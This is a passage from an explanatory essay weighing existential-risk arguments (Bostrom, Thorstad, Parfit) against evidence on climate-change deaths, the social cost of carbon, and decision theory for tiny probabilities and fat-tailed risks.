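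That is 100 million lives in expectation. At Gates's figure of $5,000 per life, saving that many people with vaccines would cost $500 billion, assuming enough children could still be saved at that price. So if Bostrom's calculation is right, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost any health programme.

### People who would never exist

Many people deny that someone who is never born has lost anything. A couple who decide not to have a child have not wronged the child, since there is no child. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, so extinction is bad mainly because it kills the people alive at the time.

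Bostrom considered this view in 2003. He estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, and he judged this loss similar in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", unless people already alive had some chance of surviving to enjoy the distant future.

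The person-affecting view reverses Parfit's answer. With today's population, the war that kills 99% of people would destroy about 317 billion years of life, and killing the survivors would destroy about three billion more. The survivors' unfinished projects, which nobody would ever take up again, might add to the second loss, but probably not enough to close the gap. This is why Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, begins his list of ethical questions on which the priority of preventing extinction depends with whether it is important that people exist in the future.

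Anyone who uses the person-affecting view to dismiss Bostrom's argument also has to give up much of the usual case for protecting later generations from warming. Large policies change when people meet and have children, so a high-emission world and a low-emission world would eventually contain different people. Lower emissions would not have made someone born in 2200 into the high-emission world better off, because she would never have existed, so under a strict person-affecting view today's emissions do her no harm.

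A less strict view avoids this. It counts the suffering of whoever comes to exist but doesn't treat the absence of happy people as a loss. It supports cutting emissions and rejects Bostrom's total, though its defenders have to explain why future suffering counts and future happiness doesn't.

### When the danger returns every century

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count, but still thinks Bostrom's calculation is misleading. His main objection, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), is that Bostrom uses cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any time in the next billion years. People alive today can mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few after it. If they prevent a catastrophe now, their descendants still have to survive each later century.

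For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years, the average risk must be below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the present risk at 15% to 20% per century, roughly 100,000 times higher. So the reduction that Bostrom calls tiny may require enormous changes over millions of generations.

Thorstad works out what one century's efforts can achieve in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model in which the risk of extinction is the same every century. Suppose it is 20%. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and a 51.2% chance of surviving three. Adding up these chances for all future centuries gives the number of centuries that humanity can expect to complete:

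expected centuries = (1 − risk) ÷ risk = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

Now suppose that people halve this century's risk to 10% but leave later risks unchanged. The chances of surviving one, two and three centuries rise to 90%, 72% and 57.6%, and the total rises by half a century, to 4.5 centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would gain one century.

| Risk every century | Expected centuries | Gain from halving this century's risk | Gain from cutting it by one percentage point |
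|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.5 centuries | 0.05 centuries |
| 5% | 19 | 0.5 centuries | 0.2 centuries |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5 centuries | 1 century |

In the right-hand column, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 20 times as much when the risk is 1% as when it is 20%, because humanity can expect a longer future when the risk is lower. Saying that humanity is in great danger in every century therefore weakens the argument that its long future makes prevention so valuable.

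The model also lowers Bostrom's estimate of 100 million lives saved in expectation by reducing this century's risk by one in 100 million. With a billion people per century and a constant 20% risk of extinction each century, the same reduction saves 50. That is still worthwhile, but vaccines would save as many lives for $250,000.

Thorstad makes a related objection to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's cost-effectiveness estimate for preventing biological catastrophes. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk by 1%. On their most favourable assumptions, this would cost 12.5 cents for each year of life saved. But they left out every other danger that could kill the people the programme saves. If the total existential risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also works only in this century, it rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best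 global health charities. With a total risk of 1%, that figure would fall to about $13, which is still less than the charities' cost.

The weakest assumption in Thorstad's model is that the risk never changes. Carl Sagan and others have suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it has powerful technologies but has not yet learned to control them. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity can expect 800 more centuries, and halving this century's risk adds another 100. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the future looks like this, and otherwise the risk stays at 20%, halving this century's risk adds more than ten centuries on average.

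Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and stay low. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of his work, complains that he takes too little account of uncertainty about which model is right. The complaint is fair, because Thorstad has shown that Bostrom's astronomical figures depend on humanity becoming extremely safe, but not that this will not happen. People also dispute how much weight to give a small chance of a vast future.

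Thorstad's objection about population may weaken Parfit's comparison more. Bostrom assumed that a billion people would go on living on Earth, but birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cites a projection that if women go on to average 1.66 children each, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Suppose the figure is 30 billion, and that the survivors of Parfit's 99% war have children at the same low rate. They make up 1% of the population, so they will have about 1% of the descendants, or 300 million. Counting both the people killed and those never born, the 99% war then eliminates about 38 billion lives, and killing the survivors adds fewer than 400 million.

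Survivors of such a war might have larger families, as people did before industrialisation, and then Parfit could be right after all. His answer depends both on whether future people count and on what the survivors' descendants would do.

### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether most people disagree with Parfit, as he expected they would. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the deaths from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater.

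Other groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth added that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage in each group who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference.

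| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the student one 196. The last group, recruited through effective altruism and existential risk networks, was 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

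Schubert and his co-authors concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and forget about the long term unless something reminds them. The results for zebras fit this explanation, since people probably feel less for zebras than for other humans. The American result for sterility is weaker evidence, because the difference from the basic version could be due to chance.

The reminder may have worked partly by hinting at the answer the researchers had in mind. The version with a very good future also promised that the survivors of the 80% catastrophe would recover, so some participants may have changed their answers because recovery was certain, not because life would be pleasant. Still, the experiments are good evidence that many people's answers depend on what they expect to happen after the catastrophe, though they cannot show which answer is morally right.

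In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. But it is easy to agree with that when no competing priorities are mentioned. When a separate group of 251 Americans ranked preventing extinction against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

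The median American in both groups put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%. With eight billion people alive, that is 400 million expected deaths. Yet the median answer in the first group was that the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention became the top priority. In another of the studies, Coleman and colleagues taught participants to multiply probabilities by consequences, but this did not change their priorities. The participants may have doubted that spending would do much good, a sensible reason to rank extinction lower. The researchers asked only in general terms whether society could reduce the risk.

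### Why the label affects priorities

If a danger will kill everyone soon and people can stop it, that can justify putting almost every other aim aside. A vaccine does a child little good if she dies with everyone else a year later, and no one would be left to learn from a policy that failed. If a danger would cause many avoidable deaths but not kill everyone, that only justifies weighing it against other problems that need the same money.

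An extinction claim therefore calls for a much larger response, so it needs correspondingly strong evidence that the danger would kill everyone, that this is reasonably likely, and that the proposed remedy would help. *Democratising Risk* warns of "response risk", the possibility that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do harm. A government that believes extinction is near might accept emergency powers or cuts to health care that it would not accept to prevent an ordinary disaster.

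Suppose a minister has $10 billion to spend. Vaccines would save a life for every $5,000, and sea walls would save one for every $100,000. Floods are a grave problem, but an adviser falsely convinces her that they will wipe out humanity. She may then spend everything on sea walls and save 100,000 people, when vaccines would have saved two million.

The opposite mistake can also lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose that a flood warning system would cost $1 billion and save 500,000 people. The minister learns that floods will not end humanity, concludes from this that they are not urgent, and spends the $1 billion on vaccines, which save 200,000. As a result, 300,000 more people die than if she had funded the warning system.

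## How many people climate change may kill, and whether it could end civilisation

Respectable studies have estimated climate deaths at 250,000, 500,000 and seven million a year. The estimates differ mainly because researchers counted different kinds of deaths, looked at different years and assumed different amounts of warming.

### What researchers have counted

In 2014 the World Health Organization projected that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, or five million over the two decades. Its researchers assumed medium-to-high emissions, but also economic growth and better health care. For 2030 they expected 95,000 deaths from childhood undernutrition, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea and 38,000 from heat among people over 65. They left out river floods, water shortages, major heatwaves, economic damage and war because they had no reliable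 way to estimate their effects. The 250,000 figure therefore covers only part of the toll, though people often quote it as the total.

The latest estimate for heat alone is already about twice as high. *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality* (Killick, 2026), part of a yearly assessment of climate and health, the Lancet Countdown, estimates a record 710,000 heat deaths for 2023 and attributes 71.5% of them, about 508,000, to climate change.

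Heat often kills by making heart disease or another illness worse, so nobody can simply count these deaths from death certificates. The researchers used mortality data covering 129 countries to estimate how the risk of dying changes with temperature. They then calculated heat deaths twice, first with actual temperatures and then with estimated temperatures without human-caused warming. The second calculation gives about 202,000 deaths, and the difference between the two totals is the number due to climate change. The method assumes that people's response to heat stays the same over time, so the estimate is too high if more people now have air conditioning.

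The WHO expected only 38,000 heat deaths in 2030, but counted only older people, assumed they would partly adapt, and compared the future with the late 20th century, when the world had already warmed.

Neither estimate subtracts the deaths that milder winters prevent. *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Nath and colleagues, 2022) counts both those and the deaths that heat causes. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, used local data from 40 countries and found a U-shaped curve, with more people dying on very cold and very hot days. The curve is flatter where people are richer or used to the local climate, because they have better heating or cooling. The researchers used this pattern to estimate deaths in countries without data and to project how people would adapt as the world warmed.

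Carleton and colleagues expect about 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100 if emissions are very high. In a world of ten billion people, that would be 7.3 million deaths a year. Without economic growth or adaptation, the rate would be about 221 per 100,000. These are net figures, so a life saved by a mild winter in Norway offsets a death from heat in Ghana. They expect today's cold places to benefit and today's poor, hot places to suffer large losses.

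They also value the deaths caused by one more ton of carbon dioxide at $36.60 on the same path. The middle half of their results runs from a gain of $7.80 to a loss of $73, so in at least a quarter of the results an extra ton does more good than harm in its effect on deaths from temperature.

In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler (2021) estimated how many more people would die by 2100 if someone emitted one more ton of carbon dioxide in 2020. He did this by adding deaths from temperature to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. His central estimate is 0.000226 deaths per ton, or one death for every 4,434 tons, which is roughly what three and a half average Americans emit in their lifetimes. His high estimate is one death for every 1,475 tons, while his low estimate is that extra emissions prevent deaths.

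By this figure, a policy that cuts emissions at $100 a ton spends about $443,000 for each death it prevents, almost 90 times Gates's figure of $5,000 for vaccines. To match the vaccines, the policy would have to cut emissions for about $1.13 a ton. The comparison understates the policy's benefits, because Bressler counts only deaths from temperature and leaves out benefits such as cleaner air, but the omitted benefits would have to be very large to close the gap.

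### How lower emissions change the totals

Both Carleton's team and Bressler also calculated the harm on a lower path.

| | High emissions | Lower emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Carleton and colleagues: value of the deaths from one more ton | $36.60 | about $17 |
| Bressler: tons emitted per extra death | 4,434 | about 9,300 |
| Bressler: extra deaths by 2100 | 83 million | 9 million |

Climate policy has diminishing returns because each further degree of warming does more harm than the last, so an extra ton kills fewer people on the lower-emissions path. Cutting 100 million tons prevents about 22,600 deaths if the rest of the world keeps emitting heavily, but only about 10,700 if it doesn't.

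Bressler's estimate of nine million deaths is hard to reconcile with the Lancet Countdown, since heat deaths at the 2023 rate would reach that total in 18 years. His model accounts for milder winters, which explains part of the gap. But the gap is too wide to treat either number as settled, and a reporter who quotes one should say whether it subtracts the deaths that warming prevents.

The high paths now look too pessimistic. Bressler's path reaches about 4.1°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. *The global temperature-related mortality impact of earlier decarbonization*, an Australian study that used his model, reports that this path assumes income per person grows by 2.1% a year until 2050 while the carbon emitted per dollar falls by 1.5% a year, so emissions per person rise by about 0.6% a year. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), greenhouse gas emissions have actually grown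 by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016. That is slightly slower than population growth, so emissions per person have fallen slightly.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), which a group of climate analysts published in November, projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C. The projection falls to 2.6°C if governments meet all their targets for 2030 and 2035, and to 1.9°C if they also keep every longer-term promise. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports similar UN Environment Programme projections from October, of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fulfil their latest pledges. In all but the lowest scenarios, a child born today could live to see far more warming than the roughly 1.3°C reached by 2024.

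The UN programme now considers warming above 1.5°C inevitable. That is the limit governments agreed to aim for in Paris in 2015. On the lowest path it thinks possible, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and then falls. Carbon Brief reports that this would require cutting emissions by 45% by 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%.

Governments did little to close that gap at the COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey. It ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, after disagreements over fossil fuels stopped countries from adopting a general agreement called the Antalya Pact. They did agree on 36 other items, including climate finance and adaptation (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026) describes progress that some groups made outside the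 negotiations on electrification, oceans and protecting mountain regions. One failed summit probably changes the forecast very little, since most of the cuts depend on what governments do at home. Climate Action Tracker's forecast for current policies has stayed at 2.6°C or 2.7°C since 2021.

### Whether warming could end civilisation

None of the death estimates includes deaths from a war over water or the collapse of a government that cannot feed its people. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that scientists have neglected such outcomes and proposed a research programme on how climate change might lead to mass death, the collapse of societies or even extinction.

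Kemp and his co-authors were most concerned about famine, extreme weather, war and diseases that insects carry, and about how each could make the others worse. For instance, heat might ruin harvests in several grain-exporting countries in the same year. If those countries then banned exports, prices would soar in the countries that import their grain, and weak governments there might fall. A second bad harvest would then do more damage, because fewer governments could respond to it. They also noted that about 30 million people now live in places where the yearly temperature averages above 29°C. If emissions are fairly high and the population grows rapidly, two billion people could live in such places by 2070, some of them in countries with nuclear weapons. Climate change could also make it harder to recover from disasters with other causes.

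*Climate Endgame* gives reasons to investigate these possibilities, but no probability for any of them. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophe but argued that climate science and public debate already overemphasise it. Their example was RCP8.5, the very high emissions path that Carleton's team also used. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, maintained that the risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

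Both sides have a point, because extreme warming is different from an extreme effect on society. Many researchers have used RCP8.5 to project ordinary harms, such as deaths from heat or lower crop yields. Far fewer have asked whether several of these harms at once could bring down governments with 2.7°C of warming, which is much more likely than the warming in RCP8.5.

*Planetary Solvency* (2025), a report by British actuaries working with University of Exeter scientists, associates warming of 3°C or more by 2050 with over four billion deaths. That figure comes from the worst category in a table of risks, not from a model of how four billion people would die. The top of Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies is 3.4°C, and that is for 2100, 50 years later.

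The philosopher John Halstead reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), a report on whether warming could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He pointed out that the Earth was more than 10°C warmer about 50 million years ago without runaway warming, and he expected better farming to raise crop yields by more than climate change would lower them. When he modelled the direct risk of extinction, he struggled to get it above one in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk, for example through a war between great powers, was about one in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above one in 1,000.

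In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within a century at about one in 1,000. That is 100 times Halstead's best guess but still far below the 10% Ord gave for AI. In a 2024 talk, Ord said the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book, because very high emissions had become less likely and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide.

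These numbers are judgements. The one for direct extinction deserves the most confidence, because physics and the Earth's past climate show there is a limit to how hot the planet could get, and people could still grow food in some parts of a warmer world.

The indirect risk is much harder to estimate, and it might matter more as a cause of mass death than of extinction. Suppose the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century is 5%, as Ord thinks, and the political effects of warming raise it to 5.5%. If the war would kill five billion people, the extra half a percentage point adds 25 million expected deaths, even if humanity is certain to survive. But nobody knows whether warming would add half a point or a hundredth of a point, and a hundredth would mean only 500,000 expected deaths. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that unlikely extremes could outweigh all the other damage from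 climate change, so an estimate that leaves them out is no more neutral than one that guesses their size.

### What a ton of carbon dioxide costs

Governments usually include climate change in cost-benefit analyses using the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of all the future harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Estimates of this cost vary even more than the death estimates.

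The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide was $190 at a discount rate of 2%, $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. Leaving out deaths can change the result even more. In Bressler's version of DICE, the cost was $37 a ton without deaths from temperature and $258 with them.

In a 2024 working paper, the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated the cost at $1,056 a ton. Earlier studies had mostly compared how hot and cool years affected each country's economy. Bilal and Känzig looked instead at changes in global temperature, which they found to be more closely linked to storms and other extreme weather than a country's own temperature is. They concluded that 1°C of warming lowers world GDP by 12%, several times what earlier studies had found. Their method may pick up damage that the others miss, but there is only one world to observe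 and only a few dozen years of good data, so it is hard to separate the effect of a warm year from that of an oil crisis or a recession at about the same time.

One prominent study of the economic damage from climate change was retracted in December 2025. Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had reported in *Nature* in April 2024 that climate change would lower average incomes by 19% by mid-century, regardless of future emissions. Other researchers then found that faulty economic data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 on a high-emissions path fell from 62% of world GDP to 23%. Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data, changed their method and still found a loss of about 17% by mid-century, but they accepted that the changes were too large to publish as a correction.

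The retraction is a good reason to distrust any damage estimate that depends heavily on one country's records. It doesn't show that the damage is small, since losing 23% of world GDP would be enormous.

For many policies the disagreement makes no difference. If a factory can cut its emissions for $20 a ton, the cut is worthwhile at any of the three figures, $37, $190 or $1,056. A cut that costs $100 a ton is worthwhile only at the two higher figures, and one that costs $500 only at the highest. So the choice of figure matters most for expensive measures, such as replacing equipment long before it wears out.

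### Which meaning of "the end of the world" fits

The evidence clearly supports only the mildest of the five meanings, that very many people will die early. Climate Action Tracker calls the consequences of 2.7°C of warming "catastrophic and unbearable". They may well be for a family that loses its harvest or a grandparent, but nothing in the projection implies the end of humanity.

Some evidence also supports the claim that large regions will become unlivable. Rising seas threaten low-lying islands, and the hottest places will become dangerous for anyone who works outdoors or cannot afford cooling. But many people already live with extreme heat in rich Gulf states, so the number who would have to leave depends partly on income. A worldwide collapse from which people later recover is possible, but nobody has a well-supported probability for it. The evidence counts against permanent collapse,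 and even more strongly against extinction.

Extinction accounts for only a small part of the expected deaths from climate change, so a low risk of extinction is not enough reason to turn to another problem. Even if the whole of Ord's one-in-1,000 risk were a risk of extinction, it would amount to eight million expected deaths. Heat deaths due to climate change, at the 2023 rate, would pass that total in 16 years. On Halstead's estimate of the direct risk, there would be at most 80,000 expected deaths, equal to about two months of those heat deaths.

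Some of these deaths are unavoidable. Cutting emissions today cannot undo past warming, so most of the lives that governments can save in the next few years will be saved through cooling, heat warnings, better clinics and protection against malaria. Climate Action Tracker puts the deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 at more than 50,000, and Europe is rich enough to have protected many of those people.

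Emissions cuts save more lives later. Most of the 74 million deaths that separate Bressler's two paths may already have been avoided, because current policies lead to a world much closer to his lower path. But those policies could still bring 3.4°C of warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected, and Climate Action Tracker reports that the United States, Canada and New Zealand are reversing some of theirs. If countries kept all their promises, the tracker's central projection of warming in 2100 would fall by 0.8°C. That would save many people in the poor, hot countries where Carleton's team expects the largest losses, but it would not affect whether humanity survives.

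## Whether small and disputed probabilities can enter the sum

Ord puts the chance that climate change permanently ruins humanity's prospects 100 times higher than Halstead does, so multiplying that chance by the lives at stake gives an answer 100 times larger with Ord's figure. Some critics think the multiplication itself stops making sense when the stakes are extreme enough or when nobody can agree on the odds.

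### An infinite expected loss

A probability distribution has a thin tail if extreme outcomes quickly become too unlikely to affect the average much. Adult height is an example, since nobody is five metres tall. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls so slowly that they can dominate the average. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the possible losses from warming have a fat tail, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can then produce an infinite answer, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

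Suppose people today consume one unit each, and people two centuries from now will consume C. Weitzman asked how much the present generation should give up so that the later one has one more unit for certain. The answer depends on how poor the later generation turns out to be, because an extra meal matters more to someone who is starving. He used a standard formula, known as constant relative risk aversion:

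value of an extra unit = 1 ÷ C^η

The exponent η (eta) measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and cutting consumption to a tenth makes it 100 times as valuable. Averaging over every possible level of consumption, C, gives the extra unit's expected value.

If economists knew exactly how much future growth could vary, they could describe growth with a bell curve, and the average would be finite. In practice they have to estimate the variation from limited data, and the true variation might be much larger than their estimate. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a distribution that is almost the same in the middle but has fat tails.

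The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Both tails give the same chance of a tenfold fall in consumption, and in each a hundredfold fall is about 1,000 times less likely than a tenfold one. The last two columns show the value of an extra unit multiplied by the chance of the fall, relative to the chance of a tenfold fall.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Value × chance, thin tail | Value × chance, fat tail |
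|---|---|---|---|
| one 10th | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| one 100th | 10,000 | 10 | about 10 |
| one 1,000th | 1 million | 0.01 | 17 |
| one 100,000th | 10 billion | almost 0 | 1,024 |
| one 10-billionth | 10²⁰ | almost 0 | 10 billion |

With the thin tail, the worst cases soon stop affecting the average, but with the fat tail they add more and more to it, so it has no limit. More data make extreme falls less likely. But with any finite amount of data, as the falls get larger, the value of an extra unit eventually grows faster than their probability shrinks.

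Weitzman thought climate change was the leading real case. He guessed at a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, based on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, plus an allowance for gases escaping from thawing ground. He called these figures "unbelievably crude". Scientists have since narrowed the range of estimates, and few would now defend probabilities that high.

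### Nordhaus's reply, and a limit on losses

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the DICE model, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but concluded that its conditions often do not hold (Nordhaus 2009, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*). In a later draft, he explained that a fat tail leads to the theorem's result only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk (Nordhaus 2010, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*).

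Suppose, for example, that each time a very low threshold is halved, consumption is eight times less likely to fall below it. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The probability falls faster than the value rises, so the average value of an extra unit is finite. If η is 4, the extra unit becomes 16 times as valuable, which more than offsets the lower probability, and the average is infinite.

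Nordhaus then used data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how quickly economic disasters become rarer as they get worse. He concluded that the theorem would require η to be at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show. But he seems to have mixed up two ways of measuring the tail, and the threshold should be about one point lower. For falls in output of more than 70%, it is about 2.4 by his own figures, not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman used. Those extreme cases come largely from Liberia, and one country's collapse is a poor guide to a global one because other countries can still send it food.

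Nordhaus's better argument against the formula itself is that it implies people would pay almost anything to remove even the smallest chance of zero consumption. If stopping a killer asteroid cost $10 trillion, they would pay it even if the chance of a strike were one in 10²⁰. Nobody behaves like this, and it is hard to see why anyone should. Nordhaus also noted that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their infinite expected cost would be no reason to choose one policy over another.

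The obvious remedy is to limit how bad things can get. Consumption cannot fall to a ten-billionth of today's level, because everyone would starve long before then. Weitzman himself set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much a society values its own survival. He took the value of a statistical life to be about 100 times an individual's yearly consumption, and thought the figure for civilisation as a whole might be 1,000 times or more.

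In his example, the chance of a catastrophe that ends life is 0.5% and η is 2. The middle row below is his result, and the other two come from applying his formula to lower values.

| Value of survival, in multiples of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10 | 5% |

The answer is no longer infinite, but it now depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman said in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that much the same was true of Nordhaus's own model. Economists have reasonable evidence about the damage from 2°C of warming, but several formulas fit that evidence equally well and give enormously different results for 10°C. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues have since worked out which assumptions about people's preferences keep a cost-benefit analysis from breaking down in this way.

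Nordhaus is right that the sum need not be infinite, but Weitzman is also right that cutting off the tail hides the most important assumption. An analyst can still use the method if she shows how the result changes with the limit she chose. She should tell readers, for example, if a policy passes only when civilisation is valued at 1,000 times a year's consumption.

### Several catastrophes at once

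Weitzman listed about half a dozen other dangers that might be as bad as extreme warming, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems. If society gave up a third of its consumption to remove each one, it would run out before reaching the end of the list.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that this causes trouble even when every probability is known. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. With η at 2, people would be willing to give up 40% to prevent either catastrophe on its own, so each project passes a cost-benefit test.

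Welfare in the example is minus the sum of 1 ÷ consumption in the two periods, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing both catastrophes is better than preventing neither, but preventing only one is best. After paying for the first project, people are poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. They would give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the second catastrophe, which is less than the 35% it costs.

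Choosing the best project first and then deciding whether to add others can also lead to the wrong plan. In another of their examples, the best single project costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it. Two smaller projects each cost a fifth and are worth three-eighths. The best plan is to do both smaller projects and leave out the larger one.

Small projects can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. If society faces many dangers, and preventing each is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%, it should prevent only about 17 of them.

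Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven real dangers, using figures they described as rough and partly subjective. With η at 2, five of the seven were worth preventing, but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe were not. With η at 4, a climate catastrophe was also worth preventing, but bioterrorism and storms no longer were. A higher η represents a more risk-averse society, which cares more about rare but severe losses, and they assumed that a climate catastrophe would be less likely than a bioterrorist attack but much more damaging.

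Cost-benefit analysis is still possible, but the analyst has to compare whole packages of projects instead of testing each project separately. Seven projects make only 128 possible packages. The problem also matters less when the projects are small compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of American GDP, so paying for it would barely change how much the country could spend on other problems. Jones's main estimate for AI safety is 15.8% of GDP, which would leave much less for everything else.

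### Tiny probabilities of vast value

A different problem arises when somebody can make the stakes as large as they like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, described it in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to come back the next day and use magic powers to give Pascal a vast number of extra days of happy life.

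Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger can do this. If the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is 1,000 days, which is worth far more than a wallet. If Pascal decides the chance is a million times smaller, the mugger can promise a million times as many days. Someone who always maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be has to hand over the wallet.

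Philosophers call a willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism. A fanatical theory holds that for any sure benefit, however large, and any probability, however small, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better. Hayden Wilkinson defended this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argued that the alternatives are worse, though he did not claim that fanaticism was attractive. For example, he argued that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, such as how well people lived thousands of years ago.

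Bradley Monton took the opposite side in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argued that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, and put his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. Pascal's first estimate, one in a quadrillion, is twice that threshold, so Pascal would have to count it. He could ignore the estimate a million times smaller and keep his wallet, however many days the mugger promised.

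Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a chance just above it counts in full while one just below it counts for nothing. Whether a chance falls below the threshold can also depend on how someone describes the possibilities. In a lottery with ten quadrillion tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below Monton's threshold, but one of them will certainly win.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that neither side can avoid an unpleasant result. Suppose a woman has one year left to live and is offered a ticket that instead gives her a 99.9% chance of ten good years, but otherwise she dies today. She would probably take it. She can then trade that ticket for one with 99.9% of the chance and ten times as many years, and keep trading on the same terms. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them her chance of living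 past today is about one in five sextillion (5 followed by 21 zeros).

If she accepts every exchange, she is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, because she gives up a sure year of life for almost no chance of getting anything. If she stops at some point, she is timid, because she turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. She can avoid both only by holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which rejects one of the most basic assumptions about comparing options.

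This is an unsolved problem for any complete theory of choice, but it matters less for the dangers in most public debates. A 5% chance of extinction is 100 trillion times Monton's threshold, and people put on seat belts every day because of risks far smaller than 5%.

The mugging also works only if the promised payoff can grow without limit. If an analyst counts only people alive today, at most eight billion lives are at stake, so a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving all of them is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a life. Bostrom's argument from future lives is more vulnerable to this problem, because it multiplies a tiny reduction in risk by an enormous number of people.

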